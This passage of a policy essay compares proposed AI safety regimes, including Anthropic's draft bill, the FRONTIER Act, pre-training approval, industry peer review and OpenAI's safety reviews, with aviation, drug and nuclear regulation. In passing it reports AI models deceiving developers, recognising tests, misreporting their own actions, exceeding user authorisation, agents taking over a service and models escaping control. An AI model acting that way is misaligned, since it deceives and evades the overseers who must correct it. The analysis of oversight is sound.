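By November Anthropic had drafted a bill with a narrower blocking power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research alone would no longer be grounds for blocking a model.

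Going through a judge protects developers from arbitrary or political decisions, a protection Amodei also wanted. But the law firm's summary includes no numerical limit on catastrophic failures like the FAA's. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people within a year, a judge couldn't tell from those thresholds whether to halt it.

Aviation's reporting of near misses is missing too. Most of the reports NASA collects from pilots are about events in which nobody was hurt. Under the June framework, developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, much faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. But the definition covers stolen or sabotaged weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have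 had to report it.

Amodei's plan depends above all on trustworthy tests. Reversing a release also works only if people survive the failure and the developer still controls every copy. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and threaten humanity rather than "just" public safety. Governments might then need stricter rules than he has proposed, but he doesn't want to write them yet and gives no test for recognising when they are needed. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, there may be no warning before that point.

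### Singapore and an international regime

In September Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's so that people would trust it. She added that this would take more research and testing, according to The Straits Times. Industry figures there were more interested in how countries agree on common aviation rules, which national regulators then enforce. Singapore already has a public toolkit for testing AI systems and an AI safety institute. Dennis Yap, who runs a local start-up, thinks Singapore could test models as a neutral party that both the United States and China trust.

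Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, believes AI can make in a few years the progress that took aviation most of a century, because people now know what they are aiming for. That is plausible for institutions, such as investigators who don't assign blame, but less so for technical rules. British regulators, for example, learned which cabin tests to require only from the Comet crashes.

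Countries can also enforce aviation's rules by refusing to let an unsafe foreign aircraft land. They have no equivalent for AI, because people can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, points out that nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft, but there is little agreement on how much priority AI safety should have. He thinks any global system will fail unless the United States and China commit to it.

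### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a plan for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. The FDA and FAA both regulate this way, and most of the plan's procedure comes from the FAA.

1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a company applies for authorisation. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop during training, and shows that its safety and security measures are in place.
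2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the company may deploy it and which precautions must continue.

The authorisation before training resembles the FDA's review before a drug's first human trial. The later steps are harder to copy. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them, that computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and that a company could use an unapproved model internally. Drug regulators can measure directly whether patients do better, but an AI regulator would need an experiment for each danger it had thought of,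 and a model might recognise that it was being tested.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. They gave four main reasons. The product is hard to define, and customers can retrain a model or give it new tools after approval. Regulators may know too little about the possible harms to put probabilities on them. Harm from AI can spread beyond its users, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it. Several companies may share the work of building and deploying one system. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval, but thought regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

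Their objections seem stronger against approval for release than against authorisation to train. Before a training run, a regulator can usually identify the company responsible and the data centres it will use, and customers haven't yet changed the model. But uncertainty about harm is greatest at that stage, because the model doesn't exist yet.

American states have since mostly chosen lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws may give regulators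 some of the experience that Carpenter and Ezell wanted for them, but the developer still decides whether to release a model.

### Peer review and safety cases

Victor proposes in the Los Angeles Times that AI developers review one another, as nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. He separates learning about new risks, which the institute does, from imposing rules and penalties. Reviewers from the industry know what to look for, and he warns that a review by people who don't can be worse than none. He admits that AI companies will be reluctant to lend important staff or reveal their secrets. He suggests recruiting engineers who worry about AI and paying them well enough to stay.

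Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than it was in nuclear power. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another their plants, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The institute was also backed by a regulator, which had already shut the Peach Bottom plant when the institute criticised the plant's owner. Victor thinks companies regulate themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise do it more harshly. In his view, the American government seems no longer able to make that threat credible.

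Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also take a favourable view of voluntary bodies. They drew eight lessons from such bodies in aviation and nuclear power, and made five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary bodies can use companies' own expertise and resources to address new risks. But they chose two industries in which these bodies had been important to safety, so their study can't show how often voluntary bodies fail. Both industries also had regulators that could ground an aircraft or close a plant.

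Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own, modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would write standards for incident reports and for testing before release, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The financial self-regulator has more power, since most American brokers must join it by law and it can fine or expel them. A government agency also supervises it. Joining the AI body would be voluntary, and its planners don't expect Meta to be among the first companies it assesses.

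Peer review depends on investigators finding causes, and on companies' models being similar enough for one company's lesson to help another. A safety case depends more on trustworthy tests and independent safeguards. In September OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before it reached the public. The senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI reports that this responsibility counts in performance reviews.

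British nuclear operators also write safety cases, but an outside regulator can reject them, whereas OpenAI's own executives decide whether the company's safety cases are good enough. They have sometimes decided against going ahead. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

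The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought Anthropic was clearly ahead when OpenAI pulled the model, so competitive pressure evidently doesn't always lead a company to release. But he also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that its customers liked and that endangered only other people.

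### Where the gate should stand

A rule that applied only when a developer released a model to the public would have missed most of the known incidents of 2026, which happened during training, testing or internal use. The definition of "deploy" in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, could create the same gap. In the text published by Rep. Trahan's office (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), giving a model to somebody mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. This makes it easier to bring in outside testers, but AISI's incident happened during this kind of testing.

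Aviation and drug regulators also control what happens before a product reaches the market. A drug company has to clear its plans with the FDA before human trials, and an aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype, which it must test over open water or thinly populated areas. At this stage, both agencies want to know that a failure during the trials would hurt few people. They don't expect proof that the product is safe enough to sell, because the company runs the trials to get that proof.

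An AI regulator could do the same before a large training run or a dangerous test. Inspectors would check that the computers had no route to the internet, that monitoring covered every run, and that somebody could stop the system at any hour. They could check most of this without knowing whether the model was deceptive. This approach relies mainly on failures staying small and safeguards failing independently. A well-built test environment would also work for the next model, unless that model was capable enough to break out.

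A single permission at the start wouldn't be enough, because conditions change during the work. In July OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. After workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid in 2002, the NRC kept the plant shut for two years, until it was satisfied with the repairs. An AI laboratory could similarly need an operating licence that limits what it may do with a safeguard switched off and requires permission to restart after an escape. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, much as the NRC stations inspectors at every plant. But these evaluators have no legal power to stop anything, and Victor thinks they aren't independent enough.

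Regulators could also require new evidence whenever a model became more capable. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like this around the start of December. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed an agreed threshold, and for the first threshold they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor it. The company would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next two fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is

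√(2 × 8) = 4

as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, and a lower number means better prediction. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures either, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

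The bills and frameworks before Congress would have the government step in at different points. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an emergency power in the FRONTIER Act that would cover development and internal use as well as release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Companies would then need that agency's permission to work on advanced AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would license the company itself, with renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

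| Proposal | What needs permission in advance | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| *Certified Safe* | Large training runs, then release | A regulator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on advanced AI | A new federal department |
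| Jayapal's charter | Operating an AI company, and releasing high-risk systems | Congress or a new federal authority |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Frontier reinforcement learning runs, use by staff, and release | OpenAI's senior staff |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also found no consensus in early December on which ideas could become law. For now, the main national arrangement is a voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September.

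### The case against copying them

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that would keep out competitors. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national requirements, which a company as large as OpenAI can afford to meet. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned standards body could shut out developers who publish their model weights. Wildavsky likewise worried that requiring expensive proof of safety would keep out competitors.

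Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by exempting companies that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion a year on AI research. That protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The draft bill gives critics another reason for suspicion. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The bill would override some state laws, but its blocking power looks weaker than some of the options in that framework.

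Regulators may also not know enough to write good rules. Amodei concedes that this is often true and gives Anthropic's own voluntary policy as an example. He expects that if the company fixes its safety requirements in advance, those that hardly matter could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but Congress may take years to change a law. Industry insiders also doubt that the federal centre that tests AI models has enough expertise or money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The objection is strong against a fixed list of tests for models, but weaker against inspecting a laboratory's network controls and monitoring, since security engineers already know how to do much of that.

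Delay can do harm too, as it did when American patients waited for beta-blockers. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and wants the FDA to prepare for faster approval of drugs designed with AI. Suppose that people would gain $2 billion a month from a new model, and a review takes three months. The review costs them $6 billion. If it has a 1% chance of preventing a $600 billion disaster, it breaks even:

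0.01 × $600 billion = $6 billion

Nobody knows the real percentage, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the review is worthwhile. Trump adds that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. A review that bound only American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and their models might be no safer.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. He and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected to new AI regulation while the White House was considering a public-private regulator, and 李 reports that the plan then stalled. There is a reasonable argument for relying on competition and the courts instead. Customers can leave a company whose models are unreliable, and a court can judge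 a harm that has already happened, with evidence from both sides, whereas a regulator has to guess at harms in advance. Companies could also try different safety methods, so one regulator's mistake wouldn't affect them all.

Competition gives companies much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers. Hugging Face and the Australian government didn't choose to be part of OpenAI's work. Liability works better in such cases, and senators from both parties have proposed letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $2 billion, so its financial incentive reflects at most a tenth of the expected damage. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a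 disaster that killed everyone.
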